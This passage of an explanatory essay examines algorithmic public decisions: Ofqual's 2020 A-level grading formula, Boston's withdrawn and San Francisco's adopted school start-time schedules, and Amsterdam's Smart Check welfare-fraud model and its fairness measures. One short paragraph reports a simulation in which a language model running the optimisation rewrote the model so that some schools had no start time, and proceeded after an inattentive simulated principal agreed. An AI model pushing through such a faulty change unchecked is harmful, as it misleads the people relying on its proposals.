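For each pupil in each subject, teachers submitted the grade the pupil would most likely have achieved and the pupil's rank among the school's entrants. Earlier research had found that about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third too high and a sixth too low. But teachers were good at judging which pupils would do better than others. Ofqual therefore relied on the rankings and, except in small classes, did not use the proposed grades.

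### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

Ofqual decided to predict the spread of grades at each school in each subject. It rejected two other approaches. Lowering all the grades teachers gave by the same amount would have rewarded the schools with the most generous teachers. Predicting each pupil's grade from their earlier results would have been unreliable and, in Ofqual's view, close to profiling.

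It tested 11 ways of doing this on the 2019 results, mainly by counting how often the predicted grade matched the real one. Each method also had to reproduce the right national results. Accuracy was thus the objective, and the national distribution was a constraint. The method Ofqual chose was among the most accurate and was also the easiest to run. For A levels it worked as follows:

1. Find the share of the school's pupils who achieved each grade or better in the subject over the previous three years (c).
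2. Use national data on how A-level results vary with GCSE results to calculate the share one would expect from those past pupils (p) and from this year's pupils (q).
3. Adjust the school's past results for the difference between the two groups.
4. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, starting from the top.
5. Move the grade boundaries for the whole country until national results match a national prediction.

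The adjustment in the third step is:

predicted share = c + r(q − p)

Here r is the proportion of pupils with GCSE records in the past group or the present group, whichever proportion is lower. A school with no such records would repeat its past results.

Suppose Nadia is the best of 30 chemistry pupils at a school where nobody has earned an A* in three years and 10% have earned an A. Her GCSE results put her in the top tenth of pupils nationally. Her 29 classmates and all the school's past chemistry pupils are in the fourth tenth. Everybody has a GCSE record. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth achieve an A* and 78.6% achieve at least an A. In the fourth tenth, the figures are 1.1% and 12.3%.

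| | A* | A or better |
|---|---|---|
| School's past results (c) | 0% | 10% |
| Expected from past pupils' GCSEs (p) | 1.1% | 12.3% |
| Expected from this year's GCSEs (q) | 2.3% | 14.5% |
| Predicted share | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| Predicted number out of 30 | 0.35 | 3.66 |
| Pupils who receive it | 0 | 4 |

The method rounds to the nearest whole pupil, so the school gets no A* and Nadia gets an A. She was already ranked first, so better A-level work could not have raised her grade. She could have received an A* if a classmate had had equally good GCSEs, because that would have brought the predicted number of A* grades to 0.70, which rounds up to one.

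The national step could also have raised Nadia's grade to an A*. It put all pupils on a scale with 100 marks for each grade, on which she would have been between four and five marks short of an A*. She would have received one if the exam boards had lowered the boundary by five marks, but whether they did so would have depended on the figures for the whole country.

Pupils at the bottom of the ranking faced a similar problem. In Ofqual's worked example, 4 of a school's 89 past pupils had failed. The calculation therefore gave a provisional fail to the lowest-ranked of the school's 35 pupils in 2020, whatever grade the teachers had proposed.

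### The exception for small classes

A handful of past results is a poor guide to how the next few pupils will do, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is small:

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of pupils this year and n₂ is the total number in the past data. If H was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If H was above 15, the formula alone determined their grades. In between, the exam boards blended the two. For an A-level class that stayed the same size every year, this meant that pupils received their teachers' grades if the class had three pupils or fewer, and grades from the formula alone if it had ten or more.

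Pupils in small classes tended to do better because they received their teachers' grades outright, and those grades were generous on the whole. About 70% of the schools and colleges that entered pupils for German or Latin had groups small enough for this, compared with 8% for psychology. The share of A* grades was 19 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.2 points above it in psychology.

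Ofqual could have offset this generosity by lowering grades in larger classes until the national totals matched exactly. It decided not to, because that would have penalised pupils in those classes for the higher grades of others.

The exception for small classes seems to have favoured independent schools, which often have them. The share of their grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Independent schools started from a much higher level, however, so their proportional rise, about a tenth, was similar to that of comprehensives. Colleges gained the least on both measures. Ofqual's figures do not separate the effect of class size from other differences between types of school.

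### How far the method met its aim

Judged by the government's instruction, the formula did fairly well. The table gives the percentage of A-level grades at each level or above.

| Grade | 2019 results | Formula, 2020 | Teachers' grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 53.8% | 64.9% |
| C or above | 75.5% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

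To keep the national distribution steady, the formula lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more.

The tests on 2019 data also looked good. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, over 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants. The same was true of 12 of the 22 GCSE subjects tested. In English language, English literature and mathematics, at least 99% were within one grade. Predictions matched the real grade exactly about as often as an ordinary examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's.

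If a pupil deserves a B and receives a C, the result counts as accurate to within one grade, but the pupil may lose a university place. The tests also ranked pupils by their real 2019 exam marks, which is equivalent to assuming that teachers would rank every pupil correctly. Teachers in 2020 cannot have done so, so the true accuracy was probably lower than the tests showed.

### A forecast is not a reward

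People expect a grade to reflect the pupil's own work, and even a very accurate forecast would have left that out. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of pupils with GCSEs as good as Nadia's achieve an A* and 42.5% achieve an A. An A is therefore her most likely grade, and a sensible prediction if the method is judged by its accuracy. But at schools like Nadia's, the calculation would give all such pupils an A, although about 36 in every 100 would earn an A* by writing better papers if they sat the exam.

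Ofqual took some account of merit, because the teachers' rankings depended on pupils' work. But a ranking compares pupils only with others at the same school. To compare pupils at different schools, the formula relied on earlier pupils' results at each school and on exams the current pupils had taken at 16, so it largely left out individual merit in the A-level course.

Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021) is a file of emails released under freedom of information law. It includes a warning, written before the results came out, that the method would judge pupils on their schools' record and "not on individual merit", and that improving schools would suffer. Ofqual had considered projecting each school's recent trend forward, but found that only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. Ignoring trends was therefore reasonable for predicting most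 schools' results, but it disadvantaged pupils at the few schools that really were improving.

Ofqual's checks for bias could not detect unfairness to individual pupils, because a group's average can stay the same while an outstanding pupil loses a grade and a weaker one gains one. Ofqual compared schools with different proportions of girls, poor pupils and ethnic minorities, and found only small differences in accuracy. It aimed to leave existing gaps between groups as they were.

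### Goals that a compromise leaves unranked

In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy, uses the 2020 grades to argue that many policies are compromises between people with different goals, and that they work partly because nobody has to say which goal comes first. People who disagree about whether the justice system should punish or rehabilitate can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set rules for emergency business loans without deciding whether it cares more about saving jobs or being repaid. But an algorithm needs a precise objective, so automating the decision brings back the disagreement that the compromise had avoided.

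Coyle argues that preventing exam grade inflation school by school was bound to conflict with fairness to individuals. The pupils who lost out were those who had worked hardest to overcome a bad start. The education secretary had set out the aim of keeping national results steady in a statement to Parliament on 23 March, so Coyle is wrong to say that the government had not stated its aim publicly beforehand. In Ofqual's consultation, 54% of respondents agreed that statistics should carry more weight than teachers' grades. But few people had seen how the aim would affect particular pupils, and it is easier to support steady results in general than to accept a lower grade because of them.

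The two goals do not always conflict. In normal years, exam boards use similar national predictions to help set grade boundaries, which keeps results fairly steady, and pupils' marks decide who is above each boundary. This compromise depends on exams, because they measure all pupils' work in the same way. Without them, Ofqual could keep the national distribution steady only by using something else to decide which schools got the top grades.

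Some scholars welcome the need to state objectives because it exposes trade-offs that officials would otherwise make in private. Coyle accepts that this might be healthy in the long run, but doubts that openness about goals can settle political conflicts where people distrust the institution. More openness from Ofqual might at least have started the argument before pupils' university places depended on it.

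### The withdrawal, and the grades that replaced the formula

Ofqual had told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it would publish the precise details of the model only on results days. The A-level results and the technical report came out on 13 August. The next day the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked the Office for Statistics Regulation to review the models. On 17 August the government backed down after anger over thousands of lowered grades (AOL, *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed*, 2020). Protest had also led Boston to drop a computer-generated plan for school hours.

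Under the new rule, described in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. National results were therefore at least as high as the teachers' grades in the table above. The share of grades at A or above rose by at least 12 percentage points in a year, after changing by about one point between 2018 and 2019.

This solved Nadia's problem but created others. Suppose two equally good pupils attend different schools, and a cautious teacher proposes a B for one while a generous teacher proposes an A for the other. The formula was meant to remove this difference, and the new rule restored it. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. Earlier research suggests that teachers' judgements can vary with pupils' ethnicity, sex or special needs, although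 the effects are usually small and inconsistent. Pupils who left school in 2019 now had to compete with applicants whose grades were much higher on average.

Teachers' grades came closer to reflecting individual merit than the algorithm's did, since no pupil's grade was limited by the results of earlier pupils at the school. But judging merit also requires a common standard, and teachers in thousands of schools had no chance to agree on one. Pupils could sit exams in the autumn, which would have judged them individually and by a common standard, but by then the university year was starting.

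### What the statistics watchdog concluded

The Office for Statistics Regulation's review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), covered all four UK nations. Each had used a different model, then abandoned it for the grades that schools had submitted. The Office found that the regulators had acted with integrity and that public confidence would have been hard to win with any model in the circumstances. It also thought the regulators had been too confident that a model could predict a single grade for each person while maintaining national standards and protecting every group.

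The watchdog confirmed that the regulators' analyses showed no widening of the gaps between groups. It considered the widespread belief that poorer pupils had lost out a key cause of the anger. Coyle says that the reductions did fall particularly on state schools in low-income areas. Both accounts may be partly right, because a method that preserves last year's gaps can still hold back the best pupils at schools with poor results.

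The watchdog's most practical criticism was that the regulators checked results mainly in aggregate and left unusual ones to the appeals process. It was predictable that some calculated grades would be far below the teachers' grades, and the review said the regulators should have examined these cases as part of their quality checks. They had also tested public reaction mainly to the process of calculating grades, not to its effect on individuals.

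In January 2021 the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms" for that year's grades. The watchdog worried that such reactions would discourage public bodies from using statistical models where they could help. But it told officials who commission a model to consider whether another approach would work better, and whether the public would accept the model's results, even correct ones.

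## School hours in Boston and San Francisco: the same kind of problem solved twice

In December 2017 Boston approved new school hours that researchers had worked out by computer, then withdrew them 16 days later. As with England's exam grades, the anger began when families saw how the plan would affect them. Three years later, two of the same researchers helped San Francisco change its school hours, and the new hours took effect. Boston had put teenagers' sleep, fairness and bus costs ahead of keeping families' routines stable. San Francisco officials could explore thousands of affordable schedules themselves, and the one they chose changed school hours much less than Boston's plan would have.

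### Why school hours determine the number of buses

A Boston school bus carries students for one school at a time and can then make another run for a school that starts later. If three schools each need ten busloads, the city needs 30 buses when all three start at 8:30, but may need only ten when they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Boston therefore staggers its start times, and could not afford to give every school the start between 8:00 and 8:30 that parents and staff liked best. In 2016 the district spent $120 million, more than a tenth of its budget, on busing nearly 30,000 students.

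A bus can serve two schools only if it reaches the second in time, so spreading start times evenly across the morning is not enough to keep the number of buses down. Suppose two schools in the north of a city and two in the south each need ten busloads, and no bus can cross the city between runs. The city needs 40 buses if both northern schools start early and both southern schools start late, but only 20 if each side has one early school and one late one.

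To find an exact cost for a set of school hours, a program has to design every bus route, which takes too long to repeat for each possible schedule. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, use a proxy instead. For each pair of schools, S and S′, they calculate a number c that is low when buses serving one school can easily go on to serve the other. If t(S) is the time at which school S starts, the program solves:

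minimise Σ c(S, t(S), S′, t(S′)), added up over all pairs of schools

The algorithm picks a few schools at random, finds the best start times for them while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until nothing improves. In an artificial district, balancing the bus routes across three start times required 151 buses, while the algorithm required 136.

The researchers first improved Boston's bus routes without changing any school's hours, which reduced the number of buses needed from 650 to 530. The district cautiously removed 50 in the first year, which saved about $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Changing school hours as well could have cut the fleet to 450.

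### What Boston asked for

Saving money was only one of the aims. Most of Boston's school hours dated from 1990, when the district adopted a policy of rotating schools between early, middle and late starts every five years. The district never carried out the rotation. By 2017, 73% of secondary students started at or before 8:00, although paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary students finished after 4:00, so some walked home in the dark.

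*Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman, is the second part of The Regulatory Review's account of the project. The district wanted later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, a fairer distribution of the popular hours, provision for students with special needs, and lower bus costs. According to Goodman, officials told the school committee that these goals had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". The district had therefore considered stability and given it a lower priority.

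The plan did very well on the measures the district chose. The share of secondary students starting after 8:00 would rise from 27% to over 94%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. Under the old hours, 39% of White students had the popular start between 8:00 and 9:00, and they were the only racial group for whom that was the most common start. About 54% of students in each major racial group would have it under the plan.

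The likely savings are less certain. The Regulatory Review says that Boston gave up as much as $15 million a year when it dropped the new hours. But Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that better routes could save $10 million to $15 million without any change in hours. Removing 50 buses saved about $100,000 per bus, so going from 530 buses to 450 might have saved a further $8 million. The actual plan would probably have saved less, because it also had to serve the other aims.

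The plan would have changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would have started at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later. The school day at Mendell Elementary would have ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10.

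### Sixteen days in December

The school committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December, and the district then published the hours for each school. An online petition against them gathered nearly 9,000 signatures. At a committee meeting the following week, about 80 people spoke against the plan, and parents held signs such as "Students are not widgets". Five city councillors and several civil rights groups also objected.

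The district first paused the plan and offered ten more public meetings. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew it. In a letter to families, quoted in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he admitted "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The district had reached about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach, but it had asked about their priorities and preferred hours in general, before anyone could see the resulting schedule. A parent might have supported more sleep for teenagers without expecting a six-year-old to start school at 7:15. Families also couldn't use the model to see the trade-offs of a different choice.

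The district kept the new bus routes, and by 2019 it was using the routing program for a third year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). Few families had to change their working day because of the new routes.

### What disruption would have been worth

A term for stability would have been easy to write. The program could have minimised:

C(t) + λ Σ n(S) × |t(S) − t₀(S)|

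Here C(t) is the yearly cost of the buses, n(S) is the number of students at school S, and t₀(S) is the school's current start time. The weight λ is the amount the district would pay each year to avoid moving one student by one hour. Leaving stability out is the same as setting λ to zero.

Suppose that moving the start time of a 300-student school from 9:30 to 7:30 would save two buses, or $200,000 a year. That is $333 per student per hour of change. If λ is higher than 333, the program keeps the 9:30 start.

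The price of childcare gives a rough idea of what λ should be. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) cites more than $700 a month for two children to stay at a YMCA from 3:25 to 6:00, or roughly $1,350 per child over a ten-month school year for each extra hour a day. If a quarter of the school's students needed paid care for the extra time, their families would pay about as much as the district saved. This ignores any savings on care before school, but it shows how cutting the bus budget can raise parents' costs. The IRS similarly did not count taxpayers' time when it audited them by letter.

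A single weight would still have missed some of the harm. A family with children at three schools could end up with three different schedules even if each school's hours changed only a little, and a formula that adds up changes school by school does not measure that effect.

The district also did not reliably keep its promise to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children. The Henderson School in Dorchester teaches such children alongside others, and the plan moved its start from 8:30 to 7:15. The Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times* describes a three-year-old there who travels with a nurse and needs almost two hours to get ready. The district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers or a transfer to another school, but did not offer to rerun the program with different hours for the Henderson.

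Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, which would have made stability a constraint. High schools could still have moved from 7:30 to 8:30, but an elementary school that started at 9:30 could not have gone straight to 7:15. The city would probably have saved fewer buses, and could have run the program again to find out how many fewer.

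However, no choice of λ would have secured families' consent, which depends on whether they had a real say in the plan. Some researchers have since tried to learn such weights from the people affected.

### Whose schedule the protest protected

Limiting changes to school hours protects whoever has the best hours now. In Boston's existing schedule, Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and how late its elementary schools started, and poorer high school students tended to start earlier than others. By this account, the protest let better-off families keep an advantage.

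Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab came to sympathise with that view. He had co-signed a newspaper article that criticised the plan and appeared on the day the district withdrew it. Later the researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were White, while about 15% of students in the school system are White. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito argues that people who understood the plan's goals would have agreed that it was better on the whole than the old hours. He also notes that the researchers could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as a school day that ended at 1:30.

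A photograph of a public meeting is weak evidence of what absent families thought. Parents who work in the evening may have been unable to attend, and those who liked their new hours had less reason to go. The district's survey had a lower response rate at schools with more disadvantaged students, so it could not supply the missing views.

The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan on behalf of many of the families the plan was supposed to help. In a letter with other groups, it argued that parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so they would find it hardest to collect a child at 1:55 or pay for care. The district itself had recognised in its equity statement that change might be especially hard for low-income families.

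The district took fairness to mean giving each racial group an equal share of the popular hours, while the NAACP was concerned with which families could cope with the change. A lawyer and a cleaner whose children move to the same early start count equally by the district's measure, but the lawyer can more easily pay for afternoon childcare. There is good evidence that the old hours favoured richer neighbourhoods, but it does not show that poorer families wanted this plan. A slower change might have given them better hours with less disruption.

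### Letting San Francisco's officials explore

In December 2020 the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) asked Arthur Delarue for help. A new state law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30 by the summer of 2022. Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had both worked on the Boston plan, joined Zhen Lian to design the new hours. They describe their method in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

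The method is called interactive optimisation, because officials repeatedly change what they ask for after seeing the results. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the researchers used a much simpler estimate of bus costs, so the program produced a schedule in tens of seconds instead of Boston's 30 minutes. They found a few thousand schedules that would not inflate the bus budget and put them in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes for the conditions they wanted and see the best schedules that met them.

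In effect, cost became a constraint. If C* is the lowest bus cost the program can find, and b is the extra amount the district is willing to spend, officials can consider any schedule for which:

C(t) ≤ C* + b

Suppose the cheapest schedule costs $20 million a year and moves 60 schools by an hour or more, while another costs $20.2 million and moves 25 that far. A program that minimises cost returns only the first. An official who sees both may well decide that sparing 35 schools such a large change is worth $200,000 a year, without having to choose a value for λ in advance.

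Delarue and his colleagues also argue that making the two teams less dependent on each other matters more than making either one faster. If an official must wait two days for the researchers to answer each question, ten questions take 20 days, even if the program runs in a second. The spreadsheet let officials answer many of those questions themselves.

SFUSD chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, so that one bus could serve three schools. High schools got one of the two later times, according to KTVU's *State officials withhold funds from SFUSD for noncompliance*. Many neighbouring elementary schools were also given the same finishing time so that their teachers could train together, a goal unrelated to busing. The district expected to save about $3 million a year, and the researchers later put the saving at more than $5 million.

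INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) says the project shifted start times across all 133 schools. But SFUSD's announcement (2021) lists 48 schools whose start time did not change. Another 27 moved by half an hour or less, 37 by 40 to 50 minutes, and 15 by an hour or more.

It is less clear how much say families had. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) write in *Let's Have a Conversation* that parents and principals could also use the tools to explore schedules, but UVA Darden and INFORMS describe only officials doing so. SFUSD announced the hours less than three months before they took effect, whereas Boston had allowed about nine months. The tools clearly helped officials understand their options, but there is much less evidence that families consented.

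### What San Francisco's parents thought

SFUSD and the researchers surveyed families and staff in spring 2022, about eight months after the new hours took effect. According to INFORMS, a majority approved. The survey covered only elementary schools and schools that combine elementary and middle grades (SFUSD, 2022), so it left out high school families, whose children gained the most from later starts.

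The researchers describe a survey of about 27,000 people. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of the data, counts 6,304 responses, so the larger figure may be the number of people invited. Respondents' average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Adjusting for differences in who replied hardly changed the result. The average was 3.41 for Asian families, 3.24 for White families and 2.98 for African American families.

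Satisfaction depended heavily on the hours a family received:

| Start time received | Average satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Average satisfaction was above neutral because enough families got the hours they wanted. Even people who received their second choice were mildly dissatisfied, so the process did not make them content with hours they disliked. Boston's plan might also have produced a reasonable average after a year, but the district withdrew it before this could be measured.

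### What the two cities can tell us

Drossman and colleagues say the Boston plan failed because people felt excluded. Martin helped design both projects, so his account is well informed but not independent. The cities also differed in several other ways that could explain the result.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 105 of 125 (84%) | 79 of 127 listed (62%) |
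| Largest changes | 22 schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
| Reason for the change | The district's own policy | State law |
| Schools before the change | Running normally | Disrupted by the pandemic |
| Time to compute a schedule | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Result | Withdrawn after 16 days | Adopted |

San Francisco's officials could tell angry parents that the law required later starts for older students. Families had also spent much of the previous year at home and had fewer settled routines to upset, which Delarue calls an opportunity to start with a clean slate.

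The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because Philadelphia also reset its school hours in 2021 and met strong opposition. WHYY's *Philly schools finalize new bell schedule running counter to doctors* reports that the district went ahead anyway, citing a shortage of bus drivers. But its plan moved many high schools to earlier hours, against medical advice, so people there had other reasons to object.

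The most important difference is probably the size of the changes, which may partly result from the method. According to INFORMS, San Francisco's officials could see how much each schedule would disrupt existing routines and could choose a less disruptive one. Boston's officials had also looked at many scenarios, but they had already ranked stability below their other goals. The comparison suggests that a district can save money on buses without moving schools by two hours. It does not show whether Boston's parents would have accepted a less disruptive plan, or whether San Francisco's would have accepted the same hours from a program that offered no choice.

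Drossman and colleagues tested the value of interaction under more controlled conditions. They took ten San Francisco schools, each with three possible start times, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, schedules. One language model played a parent, principal or official with hidden preferences, and another ran the optimisation and proposed schedules. The program found the best schedule for the simulated person 65% of the time after a conversation, but only 17% of the time when that person had to state everything in one message.

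This supports the idea that people cannot easily write down their objectives in advance, even when they try to mention everything that matters. But each simulated person had fixed preferences and negotiated with nobody else, so the experiment does little to show how a city should choose between families who want different things. It also revealed a new danger when one version of the program, which could rewrite the model freely, suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal did not notice the mistake and agreed, and the program went ahead.

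## Welfare checks in Amsterdam: a model built to respect the city's values

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Equal treatment was a goal from the start. The developers left out sensitive traits, consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested for bias and corrected the bias they found. In a live pilot with nearly 1,600 applications, the model still wrongly flagged people from some groups more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at selecting them. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

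The city gave its code and documents to journalists from the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. They tell the story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and give the technical analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent it tests to run and it returned the totals. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly, but the differences did not change the main results.

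### A label the city made itself

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to the city's investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for the money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, says that in those cases the city has "wrongly harassed people".

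The city wanted Smart Check to take over caseworkers' initial screening, so that staff would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and to keep as many as 125 people out of debt collection, since recipients must repay money they were not entitled to. It also wanted to avoid another scandal after the national childcare benefits affair and its own use of a "Fraud Scorecard", which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk.

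The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the developers took from 3,400 past investigations. The label reflected the judgement of the city's own staff, whereas the one in the American care-management case recorded what a health system had spent. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label differently.

Such a label can unintentionally pass investigators' habits on to the model. Suppose investigators look into 100 applicants with one registered address and 100 with several, and 30 people in each group have made a serious mistake. The investigators ask everyone with several addresses for bank statements, but only half of those with one address, and they find a mistake only when they see the statements. They will label 30 people with several addresses as having made a serious mistake, but only about 15 with one address. A model trained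 on these records learns to predict twice the risk for people with several addresses. As in the care-management case, an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the error.

The number of addresses on file was one of the 15 facts Smart Check used. Nobody has shown that investigators treated it this way, but the developers could not rule it out from the training data. The records also covered only people staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of people.

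### Safeguards before the first test

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each fact about the applicant. In its basic form it adds these up:

log-odds of "investigation-worthy" = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

The model then converted the total into a score between 0 and 1, and applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. An official could see how much an applicant's assets or earlier benefits added to the score. This is an advantage over an opaque model, but it does not show whether earlier staff were right to find those facts suspicious.

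Smart Check did not use gender, nationality or age, and its developers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. The City of Amsterdam knew that this might not be enough. Its guide for city developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), describes an imaginary school that removes nationality from its admissions model and still admits hardly any foreign pupils, because postal codes carry the same information.

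The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. Under the city's plan, an investigator would check each flagged application before a colleague examined it fully, and another employee would make the final decision.

The Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and advocates, was harder to persuade. The city first showed them the plan in autumn 2021, and at their urging the developers reduced the number of variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. The city carried on. Elected city councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and one felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. Recipients could therefore influence the formula, but neither they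 nor the councillors had a say in whether the city should use one.

### Four ways to measure fairness

The developers first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-citizens.

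A wrong flag can be counted in several ways. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
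| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure had more to do with the efficiency of the predictions than with harm to vulnerable people.

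The city's choice has a consequence that is easy to miss. The figures imply that staff considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others worth investigating. The two middle measures are linked:

false positive share = share with nothing to investigate × false positive rate

If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, the false positive rate would still have been 13.7/40.3, or about 34%, for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The same proportion of each group would have been wrongly flagged, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. As long as the proportion of applicants who have done nothing wrong differs between the groups, both measures can be equal only if the model never wrongly flags anybody.

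All but the first measure also depend on the city's own labels. If staff were too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the true bias was larger than the table shows. The handbook tells developers to ask whether they trust the labels before choosing a measure based on errors, and says that for most datasets they can. Here the developers had good reason not to trust the labels, because the data depended on staff members' suspicions.

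### How reweighting works

The developers tried to correct the bias by nationality, though not the bias by sex, with a method called reweighting. It makes some past cases count for more in training and others for less. The handbook attributes the method to the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, and the standard version works as follows:

1. Sort the past cases into four groups, by nationality and by label.
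2. Work out how many cases each group would contain if the label had nothing to do with nationality.
3. Divide that number by the actual number to get the weight, w.
4. Train the model again, multiplying the error on each case by its weight.

The training formula becomes:

minimise (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Suppose there are 100 past investigations, 50 of people with a Western nationality and 50 of people with a non-Western nationality. Staff labelled 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second as investigation-worthy.

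| Group | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 30 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 30 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each nationality group counts as investigation-worthy. The model is not given nationality, and it can no longer gain accuracy from facts that predict the label only because they are more common in one group. Amsterdam adjusted the four groups' weights in the same directions as in this example.

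The correction worked well at first. When the developers tested the retrained model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

But reweighting does not correct any labels. If an investigator wrongly labelled a Moroccan applicant, the model still learns from that error, only with a lower weight. The weight of an accurate label on another Moroccan applicant is reduced by just as much. The method removes the link between label and nationality in the training data, but does not directly target the false positive share. Whether it equalises wrongful flags depends on who applies later.

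Other gaps widened. The difference in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. When groups have different shares of cases that merit investigation, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so a gain on one measure does not always cause a loss on another.

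Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned officials that a model that was fair to migrants on average could still be unfair to migrant women, and one that was fair to migrant women could be unfair to those in certain postal codes. Bias is harder to detect in each smaller group because there are fewer cases to check.

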